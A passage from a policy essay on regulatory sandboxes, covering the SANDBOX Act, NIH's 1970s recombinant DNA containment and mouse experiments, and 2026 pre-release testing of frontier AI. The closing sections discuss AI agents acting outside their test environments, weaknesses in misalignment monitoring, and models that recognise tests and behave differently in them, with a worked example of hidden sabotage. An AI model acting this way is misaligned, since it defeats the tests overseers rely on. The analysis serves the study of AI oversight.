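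The bill would produce some evidence of this kind. Companies would have to report unexpected risks, harm to consumers and the number of participants, and OSTP would report to Congress every year. But companies would write their own reports, and the bill doesn't require a comparison group. If no engine failed during the test, an AI could miss more cracks than a mechanic does without anyone finding out.

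The SANDBOX Act also leans towards amending or repealing rules. Its four purposes are to encourage AI products, economic opportunities, jobs and innovation, whereas Utah's law directs its office to study the risks and benefits of AI and evaluate regulation. Each year the director would send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal, and Congress would consider it under a fast procedure with two hours of debate. The list would have to explain why each rule that an agency had waived, or refused to waive, should change. The director could recommend repealing a rule "for any reason", so a recommendation need not depend on a test. Cato's argument is sound for a well-designed waiver, but this bill does little to make sure that Congress has the evidence before it changes the rules.

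In September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argued that the bill is a general route to deregulation. The text mostly supports this. The bill's broad scope, the presumption of consent and the director's power to overrule agencies would let a determined White House suspend many rules. Some supporters like this breadth. Meta praises the bill's "broad scope" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz's AI Policy Framework*, and the law firm Steptoe expects a programme covering the whole government in *A proposed framework for enforcement discretion could significantly advance deployment of AI*.

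The bill does have limits. Each application must name particular rules, consumers keep their existing rights to sue for damages, and a company must tell them that its product is a test. Agencies would also have to weigh the benefits against the risks. A cautious director could run a small and useful programme under the bill, but little in it would require caution, and the director would have more power than the agencies that know the hazards best.

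### When there is no rule to waive

A waiver can help with a catastrophic hazard if a rule prevents people from studying that hazard. For example, a privacy rule might stop AI companies from sharing with each other the records of users who tried to design a virus. Waiving the rule could help the companies notice one person spreading suspicious questions across several services.

More often, a government would have no rule to waive in exchange for reports, because few binding American rules address AI that might escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon. A company that can already legally train and release such a model has no reason to accept reporting duties in return for a waiver. Utah could demand monthly reports from Doctronic because the company needed the state's permission to operate.

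A legislature could instead require the reports directly. Utah's lawmakers considered such a bill, H.B. 286, which would have required frontier AI companies to publish child protection plans and protect whistleblowers, with penalties of up to $3 million, according to KSL's *The trust factor*. Boyd has said that the dangers of AI have "not manifested in a way that's a real extinction level risk", according to KSL's *Does Utah need to plan for extinction risks due to AI?* His office's pilots could not test that claim, because renewing blood pressure prescriptions gives an AI few opportunities to cause a catastrophe.

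The SANDBOX Act could weaken the binding rules on catastrophic hazards that do exist. For example, federal rules control which laboratories may hold the most dangerous pathogens and how they must secure them. A company that used AI to run experiments on those pathogens could apply to waive these rules, since the bill's definition does not exclude them. The responsible agency would probably refuse, but the director could overrule it. The duty to report an incident within 72 hours would be of little use if a contagious virus had already escaped the laboratory. A sandbox law could avoid this by barring waivers of such rules and letting the agency stop a test immediately.

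## Recombinant DNA in the 1970s: a contained test of a feared hazard

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources, often different species. They usually put it into bacteria, which copy it every time they divide. In 1974 several biologists who had helped develop the technique warned that altered gut bacteria might spread disease, and asked their colleagues to stop some experiments until they knew more.

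The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, then wrote rules for containing it. NIH scientists also tested the hazard directly, by putting the DNA of a tumour virus into bacteria and trying to infect mice with it. NIH limited what scientists could do, supervised them and relaxed the limits as evidence came in, as in a regulatory sandbox, although nobody called it that.

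### How the fear began

In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford University biochemist, planned to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus. His graduate student Janet Mertz wanted to know whether bacteria would copy the virus's DNA. By June she had isolated a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their main chromosome. She had also shown that she could put it back into the gut bacterium *E. coli*, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

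Mertz described the plan that month at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), Pollack reasoned that SV40 could make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, and that because *E. coli* lives in people's intestines, the bacteria might carry the virus's genes into the gut. SV40 had already reached people by accident in some batches of polio vaccine, and a survey in 1961 and 1962 found antibodies to it in many recipients. Berg asked other scientists for their opinions, and Mertz abandoned the experiment.

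By 1974 several groups were planning similar work. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) described the danger in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, an open letter in *Science*. *E. coli* swaps genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease, so DNA added to it in a laboratory might spread among people, animals and plants, with unpredictable effects. The eleven signers acknowledged that they were judging a potential risk with little data.

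In 1974, "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as a plasmid. The letter also asked NIH to set up a committee to write guidelines and oversee experiments on the hazards, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

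Scientists "universally observed" the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The newness of the technique probably helped, as did the planned meeting, which gave the pause a likely end. But the pause also ruled out the obvious way to test the fear that bacteria could spread a tumour virus, because the test required putting the virus's DNA into bacteria.

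### Matching containment to risk

About 150 scientists from 15 countries met in February 1975 at the Asilomar Conference Center in California to decide whether to end the pause. They agreed that most of the work could resume behind suitable barriers, as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) report in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They wanted the barriers to match the estimated risk as closely as possible and to be strictest at the beginning, when people knew least. They still wanted to defer some experiments, including any with toxin genes, the DNA of highly dangerous pathogens, or more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

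NIH's advisory committee first met the day after the conference, and NIH issued its guidelines in mid-1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, a federal notice from that year. They prohibited some experiments outright and assigned the rest to four levels of physical containment:

| Level | Laboratory | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
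| P1 | Ordinary microbiology laboratory | Open benches, trained staff, decontaminated waste |
| P2 | Similar, with limited access during experiments | No pipetting by mouth; safety cabinets for work that throws many droplets into the air |
| P3 | Separate area with air flowing inwards | All work with open vessels inside safety cabinets |
| P4 | Sealed building or isolated area | Airtight cabinets with built-in gloves, air locks, treated exhaust air, a shower on leaving |

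The second barrier was the bacterium itself. Most experiments used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had grown since the 1920s. K-12 with an approved plasmid or virus to carry the new DNA counted as EK1, the lowest level of biological containment. For EK2, scientists weakened K-12 further, as Talbot explains in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. They could, for example, make it dependent on nutrients that are scarce outside a laboratory and sensitive to sunlight and the bile acids in the gut. Its developers had to show NIH that no more than one bacterium in 100 million would preserve the added DNA under conditions like those outside the laboratory. For EK3, tests in animals and other natural settings also had to confirm this.

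Scientists could make up for weaker physical containment with stronger biological containment, and vice versa. To work with animal virus DNA, for instance, they needed either a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria or a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria. But Congress's Office of Technology Assessment noted in 1981 that nobody had yet developed an organism that qualified as EK3, so only the first option was available in practice.

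The guidelines also had an exposure limit, because scientists generally could not grow more than 10 litres of recombinant bacteria at once. A dense culture holds about a billion bacteria per millilitre, or 10 trillion in 10 litres. Suppose the whole culture escaped and one bacterium in 100 million survived:

10,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 100,000 survivors

A spill of 10 millilitres would leave about 100 surviving bacteria. Using weakened bacteria therefore makes a small accident much less dangerous, but a factory with thousands of litres could lose much of that protection because of the volume alone.

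NIH enforced the guidelines by controlling grants. When Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients with recombinant DNA in 1980 without permission, he lost some of his access to NIH money. Companies without federal funding did not face that penalty. Congress considered 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and passed none of them, so private firms followed the guidelines voluntarily unless a state or city required them to.

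Scientists also had to submit their plans for review, locally and in some cases to NIH's advisory committee. The Office of Technology Assessment describes one application in which the researchers did not mention that the species supplying the DNA could make a potent nerve toxin, an omission that physical containment would not have revealed.

Non-scientists also reviewed the research. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for six months while a board of residents studied it. The members included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating oil business, and none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. Utah's medical board,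 by contrast, learned about the state's AI prescription pilot only after it had started.

### Trying to infect mice through bacteria

Two NIH virologists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, led the test of the hazard that Pollack had described. They used polyoma, a mouse virus that can cause tumours in rodents. It was a convenient stand-in for the viruses that people feared, because it spreads easily among mice and is not known to infect humans. A tiny amount of polyoma will infect a mouse, which then makes antibodies that a blood test can detect, so the team could find infections in mice that never looked ill.

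Polyoma's DNA is also short enough to fit whole into a plasmid, so the bacteria would carry every gene the virus needed to infect a highly vulnerable animal. In most recombinant experiments, the bacteria received only a fragment of foreign DNA that was harmless by itself. The polyoma experiment came close to the worst case for one particular danger, that bacteria might deliver a working virus into an animal's cells.

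The work required a P4 laboratory, and NIH had one at Fort Detrick in Frederick, Maryland, once the centre of the American biological weapons programme. A local resident, Ferdinand Mack, sued to stop the experiment, but in 1978 a federal judge refused to block it.

The team cut the circular polyoma DNA at one point and joined it to a plasmid. They then put the plasmid into χ1776, a strain of K-12 with EK2 approval. χ1776 cannot build its cell wall without a chemical supplied in the laboratory's growth medium. In a second version, the team inserted the polyoma DNA into a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. Some plasmids and phages carried one copy of the polyoma DNA, and others carried two copies joined end to end.

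The team fed the living bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. Further groups received injections of purified plasmid DNA, phage particles or phage DNA. For comparison, other mice received ordinary polyoma virus or its DNA. The researchers also used an enzyme to cut the polyoma DNA back out of the plasmids and tested it separately. If it was still infectious, then damage to the virus's genes during copying in the bacteria could not explain a negative result with the bacteria.

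None of the mice that received living bacteria became infected, whether they swallowed the bacteria or received them another way. The purified plasmids with one copy of the viral DNA were not infectious either, but the polyoma DNA was infectious once the team cut it out. So the bacteria had copied the viral DNA accurately but had not delivered it to the mice in a form that could infect them.

Some mice became infected after injections of purified material, including phage particles, that contained two copies of the viral DNA. The difference from single-copy material probably comes from the shape of the viral DNA. A single copy has to be cut open to fit into a plasmid or phage, which leaves its ends separated by foreign DNA. Two copies in a row contain a complete, unbroken stretch of viral DNA, and a mouse cell can recombine them to release a normal viral circle. Even so, the two-copy material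 was far less infectious than polyoma virus itself.

Large doses let the team learn much more from a modest number of mice than the FCA could from a few hundred customers. Suppose, in round numbers, that 30 mice each receive a billion bacteria and none becomes infected. If each bacterium acts independently, the chance that a given bacterium starts an infection is very probably below 1 in 10 billion (3 ÷ 30 billion, by a standard rule for experiments with no positive results). The evidence is this strong only for bacteria and animals like those tested.

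*Science* published the mouse results in March 1979, nearly five years after scientists asked NIH, in the 1974 letter, to oversee such experiments. Donald Fredrickson, who ran NIH at the time, blames the rules for some of the delay, writing in the preface to his memoir that they "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". A fairer rule might have given priority to experiments designed to measure a hazard, while still requiring P4 containment.

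### The dispute over the results

Critics objected first to the use of weakened bacteria in the test. The historian Susan Wright found a transcript of the 1976 meeting at which NIH's virologists planned it, and a column in Grist quotes the transcript at length. The virologists discussed instead using bacteria that could thrive in the animals and make them ill. One participant conceded that this made more scientific sense but thought it would go "politically in the wrong direction", and another called the choice "molecular politics, not molecular biology".

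These remarks are good evidence that concern for the research's reputation influenced the design, but they don't show that the team misreported what it found. Grist's two other charges are weaker. It says the results never appeared in a major journal, but *Science* published them. It also says the weakened bacteria gave some animals tumours, but the infections in the mouse experiments came from purified DNA and phage particles, and the team was looking for antibodies, not tumours. In a follow-up published in *Science* in September 1979, purified recombinant DNA did cause tumours in newborn hamsters.

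There was also a scientific reason to test weakened bacteria. The guidelines allowed scientists to put animal virus DNA only into hosts of that kind, so χ1776 was the right organism for testing whether permitted research was safe. But the fear in 1974 was that DNA might pass from laboratory bacteria to hardier ones in the gut, and χ1776 dies so readily outside the laboratory that it would have had little chance to pass anything on. Scientists would have learned much more about that danger from a second test with a vigorous gut strain, and the P4 laboratory was a suitable place to run it.

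The infections from double copies also divided people. Phages normally infect only bacteria, so a phage that carried polyoma into a mouse had given the virus a route it does not use in nature, which critics could reasonably call a new hazard. Rowe and Martin replied that anyone who handled ordinary polyoma virus already faced a far more infectious agent, so moving its DNA into bacteria had made the virus safer to work with. Their comparison holds for viruses that laboratories already kept, but it is less relevant to experiments that create a combination with no natural counterpart.

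Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon raised the broadest objection, arguing in *Nature* at the end of 1979 that the recent experiments had not assessed all the risks. For example, a bacterium that produced a hormone or a toxin in someone's gut could do harm without infecting any human cells, and the polyoma test could not rule that out, however many mice stayed healthy. NIH accepted that it needed more evidence. It published a wider plan for risk experiments in September 1979 and updated it in 1981.

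According to Grist, NIH had meanwhile announced at a press conference that "this form of research is perfectly safe". The results supported only the narrower conclusion that K-12 bacteria carrying the DNA of a tumour virus were very unlikely to infect an animal with it. This was still useful to know, because Pollack had worried about a similar risk in 1971.

NIH funded recombinant DNA research, wrote the safety rules for it and employed the scientists who tested the hazard. This gave it more control over the evidence than Britain's medicines regulator had in the AI Airlock, where developers tested their own products. But NIH had its own interest in a reassuring result. An independent group could have chosen the bacteria and the dose while Rowe and Martin did the laboratory work.

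### Why NIH relaxed the rules

The mouse results cannot be the reason NIH began to relax its guidelines. NIH started work on the changes in the spring of 1977. That June, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. NIH proposed looser rules in September, before the lawsuit over the polyoma experiment had been decided, and made its first major revision of the guidelines in December 1978, before the mouse results were in print.

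The evidence about K-12 mattered more at this stage. Specialists in infectious disease, who had played a small part in the early debate, pointed out that the strain does not colonise a normal human gut. They also thought that a bacterium needs more than one or two new genes to become dangerous, and that adding genes usually makes it worse at surviving. In October 1977 a scientist who had joined the original call for a pause wrote that three years of experience and analysis had changed their assessment of the risk.

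Scientists also learned more about genes from the recombinant experiments themselves. In 1977 they discovered that many animal genes contain stretches that the cell has to edit out before it can make a protein. Bacteria cannot do this editing, so a random piece of animal DNA is unlikely to make a working animal protein in them. Regulators learned this from research they had permitted, although nobody had designed an experiment to find it.

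The polyoma results could have influenced the next major revision, in 1980. Talbot, an NIH official, writes that scientific support for the changes over time came "in part" from NIH's risk experiments. A mid-1980s review by the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) lists such studies among several reasons for the changes, along with growing experience, the lack of any recorded harm and the advice of infectious-disease experts. The experiments probably did most to ease the rules on viral DNA, to which they were directly relevant. For the many experiments that involved no virus, the case for lower containment rested mainly on what people had learned about K-12.

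Political and commercial pressure also mattered, though it is hard to say how much. *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (Wright 2016) examines the rise and fall of the controls in the United States and Britain, and Wright's wider work emphasises deregulation and the fear of losing ground to foreign competitors. By 1979 companies saw a large market for drugs made by bacteria, and many scientists found the rules slow and burdensome. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters notes that Maxine Singer, an organiser of Asilomar, complained in early 1979 that NIH was relaxing the rules too slowly. There was also pressure against relaxing them, since members of Congress were considering a new regulatory agency and an activist health secretary may have slowed the changes.

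The 1976 guidelines also lacked a clear procedure for revising them, so any proposal to loosen them looked like an attempt to break the rules. The 1978 version let anyone propose a change. NIH had to publish the proposal at least 30 days before its committee discussed it in an open meeting, and then publish its decision. The 1978 version also expanded the committee to 25 voting members, at least six of them with expertise in areas such as law, public attitudes, the environment or public health. NIH then revised the rules about every three months.

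Each revision worked somewhat like a gate, but for a whole class of experiments instead of a single participant. By 1981, scientists could do about 85% of the permitted experiments at the lowest levels of physical and biological containment, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. About 97% no longer needed federal registration or review. Ending national review for most experiments reduced delays for safe work, but it left local committees largely responsible for catching problems like the missing nerve toxin.

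Over the first ten years, scientists made millions of recombinant DNA clones in thousands of laboratories, and Talbot reported in 1983 that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. That record is much broader evidence than the polyoma experiment, but scientists had to accept some risk before they could collect it. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the NIH rules delayed the research by two or three years at most, and he thinks the caution was reasonable given what people knew in 1975.

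## Testing frontier AI before release

Before a company releases a new frontier model, it usually tests whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, and whether it could do much of the work of AI research itself. Government institutes and independent organisations also run some of these tests. This testing is the closest thing in use today to a sandbox for existential-scale hazards, because testers look for abilities that could lead to a catastrophe while the developer can still decide not to release the model. But most of the testing is voluntary, and it lacks much of the legal structure of financial sandboxes.

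### Three ways to test early

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. In late 2024 the two jointly tested a version of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They examined its skill in biology, hacking and software development, and how well its safeguards worked. They could tell Anthropic what they found, but neither could block the release.

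Some outside evaluators work inside the companies. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their best internal models and unpublished information. The editor Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk team has. Anthropic cannot veto the risk analyses they publish, though it can require narrow redactions.

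A developer can also release a model in stages, first to a few organisations and later to everybody. This produces evidence from real work, as a regulatory sandbox does, but the developer usually picks the users and sets the terms.

| | Government tests | Evaluators inside a company | Release to selected users first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enters | Developers that agree to take part | Companies that invite an evaluator | Organisations that the developer, or lately the government, selects |
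| Exposure limit | Only the testers use the model | No extra exposure, but the company may already use the model widely | The selected organisations |
| Who monitors | Institute staff | The evaluator, using company data | Mainly the developer |
| Who can stop it | Usually only the company | The company | The company, and in 2026 the US government |
| How it ends | A report to the company, sometimes a public one | A public report, often with redactions | General release or withdrawal |

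In most cases, then, only the company can stop a release, and company policies leave a lot of room for judgment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, without making clear who would decide. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Such policies are a weak check on releases, because an outsider would struggle to tell from them which test result would stop one.

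Anthropic has since loosened its own policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a critic's complaint that the latest version drops the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it cannot show that the risk is acceptable. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own policies, so a developer that promises less has fewer ways to incur a fine. Stelling and colleagues also note that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

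### Releasing Claude Mythos in stages

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public, citing a leap in its ability to hack. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software.

Restricting who can use the model suits this hazard because the delay gives defenders time to repair flaws. If a bank repairs a flaw in May, criminals can't use it in June, however good their tools are by then. A two-month delay would help much less with a model that was good at designing viruses, because nobody can develop a vaccine and give it to everyone in that time.

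During those months, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on the model's hacking ability in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, in exploiting software flaws (turning them into working attacks). The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The evidence supported Anthropic's caution but did not show how much harm an ordinary criminal could do with the model.

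On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the public version of a newer model, Mythos 5. Anyone could now sign up, but Anthropic's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had largely replaced a limit on who could use the model with a limit on how they could use it.

A limit on uses depends on classifiers, programs that screen what people ask a model and what it answers for dangerous content, and these can fail without anyone noticing. That August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had missed until then, in the classifiers it relied on to reduce chemical and biological risks, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's review of the company's report. A limit on users is cruder, but a company can check it against a list of customers.

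Before the June release of Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, some of them in AI research. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve. But it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research project it chose poor measures of success.

METR wanted to find a level of difficulty that Mythos 5 clearly couldn't reach, but METR's tasks were too easy. It still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic, and wrote that a more confident judgment would require more time, tests and information.

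This was a weak check on the move from restricted to general release. METR's published summary covered research ability, but Anthropic had restricted the earlier model because of hacking. Anthropic also ran its own tests and did not need METR's agreement to go ahead.

The process had improved somewhat by September, when METR (2026) assessed the next version, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made a staff member available for an interview. METR worked unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. METR could read the model's reasoning and use the model for ten working days, whereas technical experts in Britain's AI Airlock wanted 6 to 12 months to test medical software.

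### Washington's voluntary framework

On 2 June, a week before the release of Fable 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It called on developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release. As the Al Habtoor Research Centre points out, the order expressly creates no licensing requirement, so participation was formally optional. The order also set up a clearinghouse through which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could share information about software flaws.

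On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The government had banned foreigners from using Fable 5, which would be hard to enforce on a service open to the public. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

OpenAI dealt with the government earlier in the release process. On 26 June it confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to the risk intelligence firm RANE (2026). *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) reported that by mid-July the administration was deciding which companies could have early access to new models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously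 made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) had made the same argument in June. By contrast, an analysis in Just Security stresses that the order invokes no law that would allow compulsory licensing, and predicts that courts would quickly block an attempt to impose it without one.

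Conner's description fits the events better than the official one. The Commerce Department used existing export controls to take Anthropic's models off the market, so it did not need a licensing law. After that, any developer planning a release had a strong reason to ask what the government wanted. Just Security may still be right about how a court would rule, but a company that wants to launch soon may prefer cooperating to spending months in court.

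The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The paper lists basic questions this leaves open, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's institute could lose the early access it depends on.

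Unlike the British arrangement, the American one has a real means of stopping a release, but it lacks the features that make a sandbox useful for learning. A developer that doesn't know the criteria can't prepare evidence to meet them, and other regulators can't judge whether the tests were any good. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the action against Fable "an arbitrary, post-hoc system", but notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases. The action came three days after launch, so reviewers can learn little from it about how to decide whether a model should be released.

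Some critics object to government vetting of any kind. AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that industry standards should emerge from experience with products in use, and that licensing would protect established companies from newcomers. This argument is good where mistakes are small and companies can correct them, but an existential-scale hazard may leave no chance for correction. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) takes a more useful approach. It calls for testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, where harm might be widespread and hard to reverse, and leaves much of the rest to routine oversight.

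### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the June order created the framework for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had already introduced a bill to require testing, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025.

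The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons and routinely do classified work. Developers of AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to join the programme and give the department the information it asked for, which could include the model itself. Government testers would then look for signs that the model might escape human control or help an enemy build weapons. A company that deployed its model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

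The bill has more features of a regulatory sandbox than the June order does. Officials would supervise the tests and use the results to recommend permanent rules to Congress, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill's approach is nearly the opposite of the SANDBOX Act's, because it would require evidence instead of waiving rules in return for it.

However, the bill requires developers to take part in the tests but not to pass them. A company could receive an alarming report and still release the model unless another law prevented it. The largest developers might also be able to afford the fine. A stronger version would let the department delay a release until the developer had fixed a specified danger. Congress has not passed the bill, which faces the same January 2027 deadline as the SANDBOX Act.

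### Why METR judged the risk to be low

A test is useful only if someone can draw a conclusion from it. One part of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* on its recent models covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report in February.

Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. It expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about, and thinks it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere. Other misalignment might appear only in certain situations, but Anthropic expects the harm from it to be low and its safeguards to prevent most of that harm.

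In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based partly on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

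The review was fairly limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not have the access that METR's six resident staff later received. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Stelling and colleagues distinguish three kinds of argument that an AI system is safe enough. A developer can argue that the system lacks dangerous abilities, that controls would prevent harm even if it had them, or that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. METR relied mostly on the first. That argument may be a good reason to think people were safe in July 2026, but it weakens as models become more capable, and the other two have to be ready before it fails.

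The limits of frontier models' abilities already seem to be getting harder to measure. METR could not find an upper bound for Mythos 5 in June, and by August models had reached the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research. Such tests can no longer distinguish a model that is just good enough to do well from one that is far better.

Progress has also sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. If those tasks are a fair guide to dangerous abilities, an assurance that rests on models' limited abilities would hold for about half as long.

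Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR was free to share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. There is a serious reason for the secrecy, since details of how to speed up AI research could make the hazard worse, but it prevents independent experts from checking whether METR weighed the evidence sensibly. A government agency with cleared staff could check this without publishing anything.

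The closer access did let METR disagree with Anthropic on an important point. In a second *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-driven research. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed, so the filing does not settle whether METR was right about the July models.

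### Can a guest be a regulator?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, because METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to give up the audit. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks cannot remove their supervisors.

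METR has published criticism of Anthropic, finding the company's evidence inadequate and its monitoring weaker than it looked. This counts against the idea that METR simply approves what Anthropic does. The objection that METR lacks authority is much harder to answer, because METR can publish a warning but cannot delay a model's release, and it has access only when invited. This resembles the problem of regulatory capture in the FCA's sandbox, except that here the firm chooses its own supervisor.

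Embedded evaluators do have one advantage over a test at release, because they can examine a model while only its developer is using it. A developer may use a model internally for weeks or months before the public can, so a government that waits for the 30 days before release will examine the model after the company has been relying on it. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from misalignment more likely through its own use of a model than through outside use. METR (2026) has concluded that assessing a whole company periodically is much more promising for this risk than assessing one model as it goes on sale.

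Tests also need good containment. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how several companies' AI agents acted outside the limits of their test environments in 2026. Regulators need to hear about such events even when they cause no harm, but the World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it examined had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

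### Models that recognise a test

Modern AI models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, unlike the bacteria that NIH observed in the polyoma experiment. This ability is called evaluation awareness, and it becomes a serious problem when a model behaves differently as a result. The FCA had a similar worry about people who knew they were taking part in its sandbox.

A model can use many clues to recognize a test. For example, to find out whether an AI agent would sabotage a colleague's work, testers might invent a company, write a few dozen emails and leave an important file unprotected. A real company would have years of routine correspondence, and its important files would rarely be unprotected at the moment an agent had a reason to damage them. The model's training data probably also includes descriptions of similar experiments.

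*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to estimate how likely each was to be a test. A model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test above a random real case, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

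These figures come from models that are now more than a year old, and newer ones are probably better at recognising tests. They also measure only recognition. If a model recognised every test but behaved as it would outside them, the tests would still be valid. Their validity depends on how much recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, which is harder to measure because testers rarely know how the model behaves when it is not being observed.

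A simple case shows how large the error could be. Suppose a model would sabotage 2% of tasks when it believed that nobody was testing it. It recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers who ran 1,000 tasks would expect to see:

1,000 × 10% × 2% = 2 cases of sabotage

They would estimate the rate at 0.2%, a tenth of its true value. Running 100,000 tasks would only make this wrong estimate more precise.

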